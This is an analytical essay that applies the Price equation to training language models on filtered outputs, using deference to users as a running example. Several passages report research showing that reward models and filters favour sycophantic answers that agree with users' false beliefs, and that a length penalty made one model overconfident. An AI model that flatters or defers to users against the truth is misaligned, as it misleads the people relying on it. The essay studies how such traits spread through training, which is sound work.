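# Rejection sampling and output filtering in the Price equation: selection or transmission bias?

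## What is the Price equation, and how does training on filtered outputs work?

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms. The first is for selection. If members with more of the trait contribute more to the next population than others do, selection raises the average. The second is for transmission, meaning any systematic difference between members and their own descendants. George Price introduced the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a short note in *Nature* that applied it to gene frequencies but presented it as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. According to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), Robertson and Li had each found the selection term independently a few years earlier. Price added the second term, which makes the account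 of change exact.

Developers of language models now use a process that looks like a natural case for the Price equation. A model writes many outputs, a filter approves some of them, and the approved outputs become training data for the next model. If the next model defers to its users more often than the last one did, an average has changed between two populations, so the equation should apply. It is much less clear whether the filter's effect belongs in the selection term or the transmission term, and no published paper seems to have explicitly settled that question.

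### The equation

A population can be any set of things. Each member *i* makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has a trait score zᵢ, which can be any measurable number. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) mentions the size of an animal's antlers and its proclivity to altruism as examples. A member's fitness, wᵢ, is how much it contributes to the next population, and w̄ is the mean fitness.

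The Price equation groups descendants by the ancestor they came from, not by their own traits. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) defines q′ᵢ as the fraction of the new population that derives from member *i*, and z′ᵢ as the average trait score among those descendants. Descendants need not resemble their ancestors. If a red parent has only blue offspring, the offspring still count towards the red parent's share, and the change of colour is recorded in the difference Δzᵢ = z′ᵢ − zᵢ. If a descendant has several ancestors, each ancestor is assigned a fraction of it.

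The derivation takes a few lines. By the definition of fitness, q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Substituting for q′ᵢ and z′ᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

and collecting the terms in zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ

Now multiply both sides by w̄. The first sum becomes the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with high trait scores tend to have high fitness. The second becomes the average of fitness times the change from member to descendant. The result is the Price equation:

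w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Dividing the two terms by mean fitness, w̄, expresses each as a change in the trait itself. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term, and E(wΔz)/w̄ is the transmission term. A nonzero transmission term means there is transmission bias. Gardner scales fitness to have a mean of one, which makes the division unnecessary.

A population of two parents can illustrate both terms. One parent has a trait score of 1 and leaves one offspring; the other has a score of 3 and leaves three. Every offspring scores 0.5 below its parent. The parents' mean score and mean fitness are both 2. The average of fitness times trait is (1×1 + 3×3)/2 = 5, and subtracting the product of the two means, 4, leaves a covariance of 1. Dividing by mean fitness gives a selection term of +0.5. For transmission, the average of fitness times change is (1×(−0.5) + 3×(−0.5))/2 = −1, and dividing by mean fitness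 gives −0.5. The two terms cancel, so comparing the parents' and offspring's averages would not reveal either effect. A direct count confirms that the average is unchanged, since the offspring score 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which average 2.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives the Price equation from the product rule for differences. The selection term changes the frequencies while holding the trait scores at their old values, and the transmission term then changes the trait scores at the new frequencies. Because of this order, the transmission term weights each parent by its fitness. A drop of 0.5 in trait score among the descendants of a parent with three offspring counts three times as much as the same drop among the descendants of a parent with one.

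In his 2012 article, Frank describes the second term as covering everything beyond selection, including lightning strikes and new sources of food, so "transmission" shouldn't be read as the name of a mechanism. In the two-parent case, the missing 0.5 might come from mutation or from a bad summer, and the arithmetic would be the same. The term can also contain further selection. If the members of the population are groups, the change within each group has its own covariance and its own remainder. Frank showed in 1995 that one can substitute these into the second term and repeat this at each level until no change in transmission is left.

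Price thought the equation applied beyond genes. Price (1970) gave the example of students on a course. If a student's chance of passing depends on IQ, and IQs do not change during the course, the covariance alone gives the difference between the mean IQ of those who enter and the mean IQ of those who complete it. If IQs do change, the second term is needed too. Nobody reproduces in this example, so the student who finishes counts as the "descendant" of the student who started, and fitness is completion. Anyone who applies the equation outside biology has to make choices of this kind. According to Gardner, an appeal to selection must specify the units, the population they make up, the trait in question, and the quantity that serves as fitness.

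### Training on filtered outputs

The training procedure is commonly called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or rejection fine-tuning for short. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard method for training agents, language models that act through software tools over many turns.

Training on filtered outputs starts with a collection of prompts, usually questions or tasks. A model, the teacher, answers each prompt several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answers differ. A filter then evaluates each answer. The filter may be a fixed rule, a suite of software tests, a classifier, a human reviewer or a reward model (a second model that scores outputs). The developer keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest, a process called rejection sampling. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights of a model, the student,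 so that it assigns higher probability to the kept answers. The student can then become the teacher for another round, as in STaR and expert iteration.

Filters often require more than a correct answer. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on weather-reporting agents, accepts a run only if the answer gets full credit from the verifier, the agent has called the required tool at least once, and the final answer has a valid format, among other conditions. It keeps at most two qualifying runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The filter can therefore select for brevity as well as correctness. The share of runs it removes also depends on the teacher model. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 31.7% of runs earned full credit with the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

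Filtering also changes the mix of prompts in the training data. If a developer draws a fixed number of answers per prompt and pools those that pass, each prompt is weighted in proportion to its pass rate (*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, 2026), and prompts that the teacher never solves drop out. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) uses the tightest possible cap, one answer per prompt. The teacher writes eight answers, and the verifier keeps the first one that passes, if any does.

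The teacher and student can be the same model or different ones. In *Reasoning Reranking*, a frozen copy of the model writes the answers, and the developers continue training from that same copy. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter student on about 60,000 successful runs from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the teacher had already been through reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the developers used its filtered answers to retrain a checkpoint from before that stage. That student is closer to an earlier version of the teacher than to its successor. These differences affect which model counts as a descendant of which.

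A fairly simple example with published numbers comes from software engineering. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public. They selected 7,249 programming tasks, each consisting of a reported problem in a real code repository and a set of tests that a correct repair must pass. The model attempted the tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept only the runs whose repair passed the tests. That left 6,548 runs, or about 9% of the roughly 72,500 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on these runs in a single pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of repair tasks, the share of problems that the model solved on one attempt went from 11.4% to 20.5%. (A later stage of reinforcement learning took it to 39.0%, but that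 is a different procedure.)

The gain is far larger than the measurement error, which was under half a percentage point for both figures, but its cause is harder to identify. The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands. Runs full of bad commands presumably seldom end in a working repair, so a filter that looks only at test results would tend to remove many of them too. But the researchers also masked the turns in the kept runs that had triggered formatting errors, so the student saw those turns as context without learning to reproduce them. The before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the filter, the masking, and practice on this kind of task.

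Slinko and colleagues took the masking idea further. They had a critic model assess every step of the failed runs, masked the steps it judged wrong, and trained on the rest. On the same benchmark, leaving out failed runs raised the resolution rate by 2.4%, while masking individual steps raised it by 3.7%. A developer can therefore choose whether to filter whole runs or single steps within them.

The student learns nothing directly from rejected outputs, because fine-tuning rewards the kept texts and doesn't penalize the others. Golubev and colleagues describe a related hazard in reinforcement learning, where failures normally carry a penalty. Some developers drop runs that exceed the length limit, to reduce noise. In many of these runs the agent was stuck in a loop, so dropping them removes the penalty for looping and can make it more frequent.

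These papers offer less evidence about repeated rounds. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two successive rounds of rejection fine-tuning. The first raised the score on turn-based tasks from 51.5% to 63.5% for one version of the trained model and 71.0% for the other. After the second round, both versions scored 68.5%. With 200 test cases and intervals of six or seven points on either side, it is hard to tell whether the second round added anything.

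### Deference as a running example

The question about the Price equation is usually more pressing for values than for skills such as solving programming tasks. A "value" here is a measured disposition, meaning how often, or how strongly, a model's outputs show some pattern when it answers a given set of prompts. For example, to measure deference to the user, a grader marks an output 1 if it gives way to the user's opinion and 0 if it does not, and the model's trait score is the average over many outputs. This score does not show what the model believes or wants, or whether it has wants at all. It also depends on the grader and the prompts, so both must stay fixed for a comparison between teacher and student to be meaningful.

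Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher writes 100 outputs, of which 40 are deferential and 60 are not, and a filter keeps 30 of each kind. Whatever the filter checks, deferential outputs are more likely to pass it. An output's chance of passing is its acceptance probability, *a*.

| | Written by the teacher | Kept by the filter | Acceptance probability (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential (z = 1) | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
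| Not deferential (z = 0) | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| All outputs | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Average trait score | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

A developer trains a student on the 60 kept outputs and tests it on the same prompts. The student is deferential 56% of the time, compared with 50% in its training data. The learning shift is the student's average minus the average of the kept outputs, here +0.06. It could also have been negative or zero, because fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model reproduces the proportions in its data.

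Deference rises from 0.40 in the teacher to 0.56 in the student. The table alone is not enough to determine which term of the Price equation accounts for this 0.16-point increase. Applying the equation requires first choosing a population, a measure of fitness and a rule for tracing descendants, and the population in this example could be either the outputs or the models that write them.

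## Is a filter selection when the outputs are the population?

If the outputs are the population, filtering seems to be selection in the ordinary sense of picking some items out of a larger set. The filter in the running example keeps 60 of the teacher's 100 answers and discards 40. Biologists mostly use the Price equation for parents and offspring, but an answer that passes a filter is the same answer as before, just as the students in Price's example of a course remain the same students.

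In *The Nature of Selection*, Price (1995) proposed a definition that covers both kinds of case. He wrote the paper in about 1971, and it was published twenty years after his death. According to Frank's note at the head of the paper, Price argues that science needs a general theory of selection but doesn't supply a complete one.

### Price's definition of selection

Price distinguished subset selection from Darwinian selection. In subset selection, someone picks part of a set by some criterion, as a shopper might take 7 apples from a box of 12. In Darwinian selection, nobody does the picking, and the offspring are new individuals rather than a subset of the parents.

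Price imagined a row of flasks, each holding a solution of a different concentration. Someone pours part of each flask into its own beaker. If the beakers receive more of the strong solutions than of the weak ones, the average concentration is higher in the beakers than in the flasks. In this picture, selection means taking different amounts from the flasks in relation to their concentrations.

Price called the flasks and beakers "packages". The second population is a "corresponding set" if every package in the first has exactly one counterpart in the second. The counterpart may hold the same material, copies of it, something derived from it, or nothing. An apple the shopper leaves behind corresponds to an empty package, so the 12 apples correspond to 12 packages, 5 of them empty. In Darwinian selection, each parent corresponds to a package that holds its genetic contribution to the next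 generation.

Price then defined selection in relation to a property as any process that produces a corresponding set in which the amounts are non-randomly related to that property. He deliberately left preferences and decisions out of the definition, so a suite of software tests can select just as a human reviewer can. Because selection is defined in relation to a particular property, a filter that rejects long answers selects for brevity, but it selects for deference only if deferential answers tend to differ in length from the others.

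The definition excludes random picking. Price remarked that a shopper who had bought "Selected Eggs" would object on learning that the seller had picked them at random. The Price equation does not exclude it, because its selection term, the covariance, includes the effects of chance. If a developer kept 60 of the 100 answers by lottery, the deferential share among them would typically differ from 40% by about four percentage points, and that difference would appear in the selection term. Using each answer's acceptance probability instead of the actual verdict removes this effect of chance, since a lottery gives every answer the same probability.

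Price also showed how a whole generation fits the model, using a small flock of domestic fowl. He divided the generation into selection, redistribution and selection again. The parents carried 12 gene copies, 7 of them copies of a certain gene, a frequency of 0.58. Carriers contributed to fewer offspring, so the frequency fell to 0.50 among the 18 gene copies that went into the next generation. Those copies then combined into nine fertilized eggs. The parentage is complicated, but this redistribution leaves the number of copies of each gene unchanged. Two of the nine offspring then died before hatching, which lowered the frequency by a further 0.07.

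Repeated training on filtered outputs follows a similar order. A filter acts on the teacher's answers, fine-tuning combines the kept answers into one set of weights, and another filter may then act on the student's answers. The middle step differs because fine-tuning can change the average trait score, whereas redistribution leaves gene copies intact and so cannot change their frequency. Any account of training therefore needs a term for the change that fine-tuning causes.

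### The output account

Price never discussed language models, so applying his definition to them is an inference. In the output account, the population is the set of outputs the teacher generates, and an output's fitness is its acceptance probability, *a*. A rejected output corresponds to an empty package.

The derivation is short. An output's weight in the kept set is proportional to *a*, so the average trait score of the kept outputs is E(az)/E(a). Subtracting the average for all outputs gives

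E(az)/E(a) − E(z) = [E(az) − E(a)E(z)]/E(a) = Cov(a, z)/E(a)

This is the selection term of the Price equation with *a* in the place of fitness. The filter itself contributes no transmission term, because an output has the same text, and so the same trait score, before and after it passes. (A reviewer who edited the outputs would change that.)

In the running example, E(az) is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and E(a)E(z) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The covariance is therefore 0.06. Dividing it by the mean acceptance probability, 0.6, gives a selection term of +0.10, which matches the rise in the table.

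To extend the account to the student, we have to decide which of the student's outputs descend from which kept outputs. Nobody can trace a single answer from the student back to a single training example, because fine-tuning blends the examples. But if we credit each kept output with an equal share of the student's outputs, the transmission term is the same however we match them. The descendants' average is the student's average, 0.56, and their ancestors' average is that of the kept outputs, 0.50. The transmission term is the difference, which is the learning shift of +0.06. The whole change of 0.16 is then 0.10 from selection and 0.06 from transmission.

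So the output account classifies the filter as selection. One could object, with some force, that this is true by construction, since the account defines fitness as acceptance by the filter. If a student were trained so briefly that it still deferred 40% of the time, the output account's selection term would be +0.10 and its learning-shift term −0.10, although the model's behavior had not changed. The selection term measures the filter's effect on the training data, whether or not the student learned from that data.

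Pooling different prompts can cause a similar problem. Suppose the teacher answers two prompts 100 times each. On the easy prompt, 80% of answers pass the filter and 60% are deferential; on the hard one, 20% pass and 20% are deferential. Within each prompt, deferential answers are as likely to pass as the others. The average trait score is 0.40 over all 200 answers and 0.52 over the kept set, which contains 80 answers to the easy prompt and 20 to the hard one. The selection term is therefore +0.12, but all of it comes from the change in the mix of prompts. A student that learned to answer each prompt exactly as the teacher does would score 0.40 on an equal mix, so the learning shift would be −0.12. It is better to calculate the selection term separately for each prompt and then average the results in the proportions used for testing.

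### The fitness that different filters assign

For a single prompt, the relative fitness that a filter gives an output is the output's fitness divided by the mean fitness. Outputs with a relative fitness above 1 make up a larger share of the training data than of the teacher's outputs, and those below 1 make up a smaller share. Let *r* be the score, or reward, that a filter uses to rank outputs.

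A threshold filter keeps every output whose reward is high enough. An output that passes has a relative fitness of 1/P(pass), no matter how far its reward exceeds the threshold, and any other output has a relative fitness of 0. If a tenth of the outputs pass, each one that passes counts ten times as much as it did before filtering.

Best-of-*n* draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(r) be the fraction of the teacher's outputs with a reward of *r* or less. Whether an output with reward *r* is kept now depends on the other *n* − 1 draws, which must all score lower. If rewards vary continuously, without ties, this has probability F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. The average probability is 1/n, so the relative fitness is n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. Outputs below about the 63rd percentile of reward become a smaller share of the outputs under best-of-4, and this cutoff rises to about the 83rd percentile under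 best-of-16.

Soft weighting keeps every output and gives each a weight proportional to exp(r/b), where *r* is the output's reward and *b* is a positive number the developer chooses. An output's relative fitness is therefore exp(r/b)/E[exp(r/b)]. A smaller *b* concentrates the weight on the outputs with the highest rewards. The same formula describes the ideal result of a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

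*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves results that match the output account for two of these filters. For soft weighting, the change in any measured behavior equals its covariance with exp(r/b), divided by the average of exp(r/b). For best-of-*n*, the change is *n* times the covariance of the behavior with F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. Both expressions are selection terms in a different notation.

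Filters that work quite differently can also assign nearly the same fitness. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identified a case in which best-of-*n* and soft weighting agree exactly. It requires F(r) to rise exponentially up to some maximum reward, which makes F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ an exponential function of *r* too. They also proved that, in a simplified model of text, the per-token difference between the two methods shrinks to zero as outputs get longer, but only if *n* grows exponentially with output length. The result therefore doesn't show that best of 16 approximates soft weighting on a long answer.

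### How strongly a filter selects

Breeders measure the strength of selection by *selection intensity*. For a filter, this is the average reward of the kept outputs minus the average reward of all outputs, in standard deviations of the reward. The table gives intensities for normally distributed rewards, and the relative fitness of a fairly good output and a very good one.

| Filter | Relative fitness at the 60th percentile | Relative fitness at the 95th percentile | Selection intensity |
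|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Keep the top 10% | 0 | 10.00 | 1.75 |
| Best of 4 | 0.86 | 3.43 | 1.03 |
| Best of 16 | 0.01 | 7.41 | 1.77 |
| Soft weighting, with b equal to one standard deviation of the reward | 0.78 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

The intensities for best-of-*n* are the expected values of the largest of *n* standard normal draws. The largest draw is an order statistic, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyzes best-of-*n* using order statistics.

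Best of 16 selects about as strongly as keeping the top 10%, although it keeps only one output in 16. A threshold that kept the same share, 6.25%, would have a selection intensity of 1.97. Best-of-*n* is weaker because it keeps the winner of every batch, including poor batches, and discards the runner-up in good ones.

Intensity describes the change in reward. To find the change in another trait, suppose that the trait and the reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ. An output whose reward is one standard deviation above average then has, on average, a trait score that is ρ standard deviations above average. The filter acts only on the reward, so the shift in the trait is

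shift = ρ × (standard deviation of the trait) × (selection intensity)

Suppose, for example, that a deference score has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the reward. Keeping the top half of outputs by reward raises the average score by 2.4 points, and keeping the top tenth raises it by 5.3. Best of 4 raises it by 3.1 points and best of 16 by 5.3. Stronger filtering has diminishing effects, because moving from the top half to the top tenth discards four-fifths of the remaining outputs but only slightly more than doubles the shift.

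Even a weak correlation can matter at these intensities. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, with 64 candidate answers to each prompt. On one set of open-ended prompts, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. If the normal approximation holds, best of 16 at that correlation would change the average length of the kept answers by about 0.18 standard deviations.

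The approximation can fail badly when rewards aren't normally distributed. Suppose that half of a teacher's answers are deferential. Every non-deferential answer has a reward of 1. Among the deferential ones, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, so their average is 0.3. A lenient filter that keeps rewards above 0.5 cuts the deferential share from 50% to about 9%. A strict filter that keeps rewards above 2 raises it to 100%. Shapira and colleagues warn that something similar can happen with soft weighting, where a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift as optimization gets stronger. A pilot run with a lenient filter may therefore give the wrong idea of what a strict one will do.

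### Reward models, classifiers and human reviewers

The formulas so far take the reward as given. In practice, a judge assigns it, and different judges produce acceptance probabilities in different ways.

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that these comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would fit the same choices equally well. This doesn't affect best-of-*n*, which compares answers to the same prompt, but a single threshold for all prompts would keep more answers to some prompts merely because their scores happen to be high. The choice of rule can therefore change what the same reward model selects for.

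A classifier learns to tell good examples from bad or ordinary ones, and the developer keeps whatever scores above a threshold. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that filter web pages for training. An ideal classifier ranks a page by how much more common such pages are in the good set than in the ordinary set. A page can score well because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't typical of the good set. In some of the paper's experiments, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages were worse at predicting the good set than models trained on unfiltered pages. The argument about ranking also applies to a classifier that filters model outputs, so any feature that differs between the two sets of examples, including one the developer never noticed, can affect which outputs are accepted.

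Human reviewers either approve or reject each output, but its acceptance probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because reviewers disagree with one another and judge inconsistently. If each output goes to one reviewer at random, its acceptance probability is the average across reviewers, and the covariance between acceptance probability and the trait is the average of the reviewers' individual covariances. A reviewer who favors deference can therefore offset one who dislikes it, but a preference they share still contributes to the covariance.

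Requiring a second approval, which a developer might well add as a safeguard, can increase the effect of a preference the reviewers share. In the running example, suppose two reviewers must independently approve each answer, and each passes deferential answers with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.50. The chance of two approvals is then 0.5625 for deferential answers and 0.25 for the rest. On average, 22.5 of the 40 deferential answers and 15 of the other 60 survive, so the deferential share of the kept set is 60%. The selection term rises from +0.10 with one reviewer to +0.20 with two.

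Reward models often replace human reviewers, which changes the acceptance function. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's when an answer had more of some superficial feature. The rate of miscalibration was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, and about 15% for structured formatting. Language models used as evaluators also differed from human preferences, most on length and vagueness.

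### Traits that nobody asked the judge to assess

Price gave an example of a property that selection changes indirectly. A prospector collects samples of a mineral in which gold and silver occur together. He chooses samples by their gold, which is easier to see, and they turn out to be rich in silver too. In the output account, deference can change in the same way when a filter selects for a property correlated with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the term "trait hitchhiking" for the corresponding effect in reinforcement learning, where a trait that the reward never scores changes because it is correlated with the reward.

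The selection term alone cannot show whether a judge is at fault. Suppose two judges are each meant to check only whether an answer is correct. The first does so perfectly, but 75% of the deferential answers it sees are correct and only 50% of the others are, perhaps because the users in this data are usually right. The second judge sees a batch in which half of each kind are correct, and it passes all the correct answers plus half of the incorrect deferential ones. Both judges accept deferential answers with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.50, and both have a selection term of +0.10. To tell them apart, the developer has to compare acceptance rates among answers that are equally correct. Among incorrect answers, only the second judge accepts deferential ones more often than the others.

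Fein and colleagues made a comparison of this type, using questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer. When they added a user's suggestion of an incorrect answer to the prompt, the five reward models favored the incorrect answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Each model had already got these questions right, so ignorance of the answer is an unlikely explanation. Wording also had a large effect. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A filter built on these models would tend to select for agreement with the user and confident wording, even if its developer wanted only accuracy.

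Judges can acquire such preferences from the people who trained them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's false belief, using 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward.

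These percentages describe only the judges, but the size of the selection term also depends on the teacher. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), where *p* is the share of outputs with the trait, and a₁ and a₀ are the acceptance probabilities with and without it. In the running example, *p* is 0.4 and the selection term is +0.10. If the teacher were deferential only 5% of the time, the same judge would produce a selection term of +0.02. If the teacher were never deferential, the term would be zero, because there would be no deferential outputs for the filter to keep. Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, so we can't tell from their balanced sets how large the shift would be for a teacher without that instruction.

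Written instructions to the judge don't reliably remove an unintended preference. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared answers using a constitution, a document of principles, that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to its choices, and the weight on sycophancy was still positive. They could correct this by prohibiting positive weights on undesirable traits, but only for traits someone had listed as undesirable.

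Correcting one preference can also strengthen selection on another trait. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and penalized long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained without the penalty. One plausible reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty favors answers without them. The experiment didn't use a one-off filter, but the same could happen with one, because a length penalty changes each answer's probability of acceptance, and so the covariance between acceptance and every trait related to length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a corrected judge on the answers it selects from at least two models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length. The judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark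 would not reveal the problem, because the covariance depends on the outputs available to the filter.

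## Where does the filter's effect go when the models are the population?

Deference rises by 0.16 points in the running example. If we count outputs, +0.10 of that is selection, which comes from the filter, and +0.06 is transmission, which is the learning shift. If we count models instead, with the same teacher, filter and student, the selection term is zero and all 0.16 points go into the transmission term.

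### One teacher and one student

In the model account, the population is a set of models. A model's trait score is its average over many outputs, and its fitness is how much training data it supplies or how many students it has. A student descends from whichever teacher generated its training data, even if its weights began as a copy of another model's.

The population in the running example is a single teacher. Nothing varies, so the covariance and the selection term are both zero. With only one teacher, fitness cancels out of the transmission term, which leaves the student's trait score minus the teacher's, 0.56 − 0.40 = +0.16.

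This is a weak argument for calling the filter transmission bias, because the covariance would be zero for any filter, including one that kept only deferential outputs. Selection can appear in the model account only if there are at least two teachers that differ in both trait score and fitness.

Biologists who study groups are used to this kind of reclassification. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) begins any problem by choosing a level of organization, such as the cell, the individual or the group. Selection inside a unit at that level then counts as transmission bias, along with mutation and random fluctuations. One of his examples, from Van Valen, is body size in mammals. Genera of small mammals produce new genera faster than genera of large ones, but selection within each genus favors larger bodies. If genera are the population,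 selection within each genus counts as transmission bias.

A teacher and its outputs fit this pattern if we treat the outputs as members of a group. Frank points out that the mathematics works for essentially any grouping, with or without interaction or clear boundaries, although most possible groupings have no biological meaning. The outputs don't interact as the cells in a body do, so one could object that they aren't an interesting group, but grouping them by teacher is at least useful because developers often have to decide which teacher to use.

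Applying Frank's scheme to teachers and students is an inference. Soubki and colleagues treated outputs as the population when they derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) comes closer to treating models as the population. Its population is a set of alternative parameter vectors (the lists of numbers that define models), and fitness is performance. But the trait it tracks is the parameters themselves, not a behavior such as deference.

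### The nested Price equation

The two accounts are consistent because the transmission term for models contains the selection term for outputs. To derive this, let *i* stand for a teacher, and let each output's fitness be its acceptance probability. Then w̄ᵢ is the average fitness of teacher *i*'s outputs and z̄ᵢ is their average trait score. If every teacher writes the same number of outputs, w̄ᵢ is proportional to how much training data the teacher can expect to supply, so it can serve as the teacher's fitness. (If the numbers differ, each teacher counts in proportion to its share of the outputs.) The Price equation for the teachers is

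w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ) + E(w̄ᵢΔz̄ᵢ)

The quantity inside the last term, w̄ᵢΔz̄ᵢ, has the same form as the left side of the equation. We can therefore write a separate Price equation for the outputs of each teacher:

w̄ᵢΔz̄ᵢ = Covᵢ(w, z) + Eᵢ(wΔz)

Here Covᵢ and Eᵢ are the covariance and the average over teacher *i*'s outputs alone. Substituting this into the equation for teachers gives

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ) + E[Covᵢ(w, z)] + E[Eᵢ(wΔz)]

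This is the nested Price equation. According to Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, Price produced a multilevel equation that divides selection into components between and within groups. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) uses a form with the same three terms for chemical systems, where the terms represent selection between groups, selection within groups, and transmission during replication. In training, they represent selection between teachers, selection among each teacher's outputs, and the learning shift.

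The model account and the output account disagree only about the middle term:

| | Selection between teachers | Selection among each teacher's outputs | Learning shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | Selection | Transmission | Transmission |
| Output account | Selection | Selection | Transmission |
| Size in the running example | 0 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

We can also group the outputs by prompt instead of by teacher. In the earlier example of an easy prompt and a hard one, this makes the between-group term of the nested equation +0.12 and the within-group term zero. The expansion can continue to further levels, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) also describes, so a developer could divide the outputs by teacher, then by prompt, and then look at single answers.

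### Two teachers and a shared set of training data

With two teachers, selection can fall on both sides of the division. Suppose teacher A is deferential 20% of the time and teacher B 60%. Each writes 100 outputs, and the filter from the running example keeps 75% of the deferential outputs and 50% of the others.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score of all outputs | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
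| Deferential outputs kept | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Other outputs kept | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total kept | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Average trait score of kept outputs | 0.273 | 0.692 | 0.500 |

The pooled average rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Part of this is because B, the more deferential teacher, supplies 65 of the 120 kept outputs instead of half of them. To isolate that part, keep each teacher's trait score at its original value and change only the shares:

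(55 × 0.2 + 65 × 0.6)/120 − 0.4 = 1/60

The rest comes from the change within each teacher's outputs. A's average goes up by 0.073 and B's by 0.092. Weighting these by the teachers' shares of the kept outputs gives 5/60.

The nested equation gives the same result. The covariance between the teachers' acceptance rates (0.55 and 0.65) and their trait scores is 0.01. The covariances within the teachers' outputs are 0.04 for A and 0.06 for B, which average 0.05. Dividing 0.01 and 0.05 by the overall acceptance rate of 0.6 gives 1/60 and 5/60.

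So the output account has a selection term of +0.10, while the model account has a selection term of about +0.017 and a transmission term of about +0.083. *The Price equation program* (2018) likewise interprets the selection term for groups of individuals as selection between groups, and the transmission term as selection between individuals within groups.

If the developer trains one student on all 120 outputs, the student has two ancestors. We can assign 55/120 of it to A and 65/120 to B. If the student is deferential 56% of the time, the learning shift adds another 0.06 to the model account's transmission term, bringing the term to about +0.143.

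### How the split depends on the teachers

The filter would raise the pooled average from 0.4 to 0.5 for any two teachers whose trait scores average 0.4, because together they write 80 deferential outputs and 120 others. But if both teachers were deferential 40% of the time, they would have equal fitness, and all of the +0.10 would be selection within teachers. If one were never deferential and the other were deferential 80% of the time, two-thirds of the +0.10 would be selection between teachers.

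Frank's analysis of groups explains the pattern. He defines *r* as the share of a trait's total variance that lies between groups rather than within them. In the example with trait scores of 0.2 and 0.6, the variance between teachers is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.24, so *r* is 1/6. Selection between teachers is also 1/6 of total selection. The fractions match because acceptance rises by 0.25 as the trait score goes from 0 to 1, whether we compare single outputs or teachers' averages. They would no longer match if acceptance rates also depended on the teacher.

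At one extreme, a group may have no internal variation. Frank discusses microbial colonies founded by genetically identical cells. Without mutation, the cells in a colony stay identical, so selection can act only between colonies. Similarly, if a teacher always deferred, no filter could change the average deference of its outputs.

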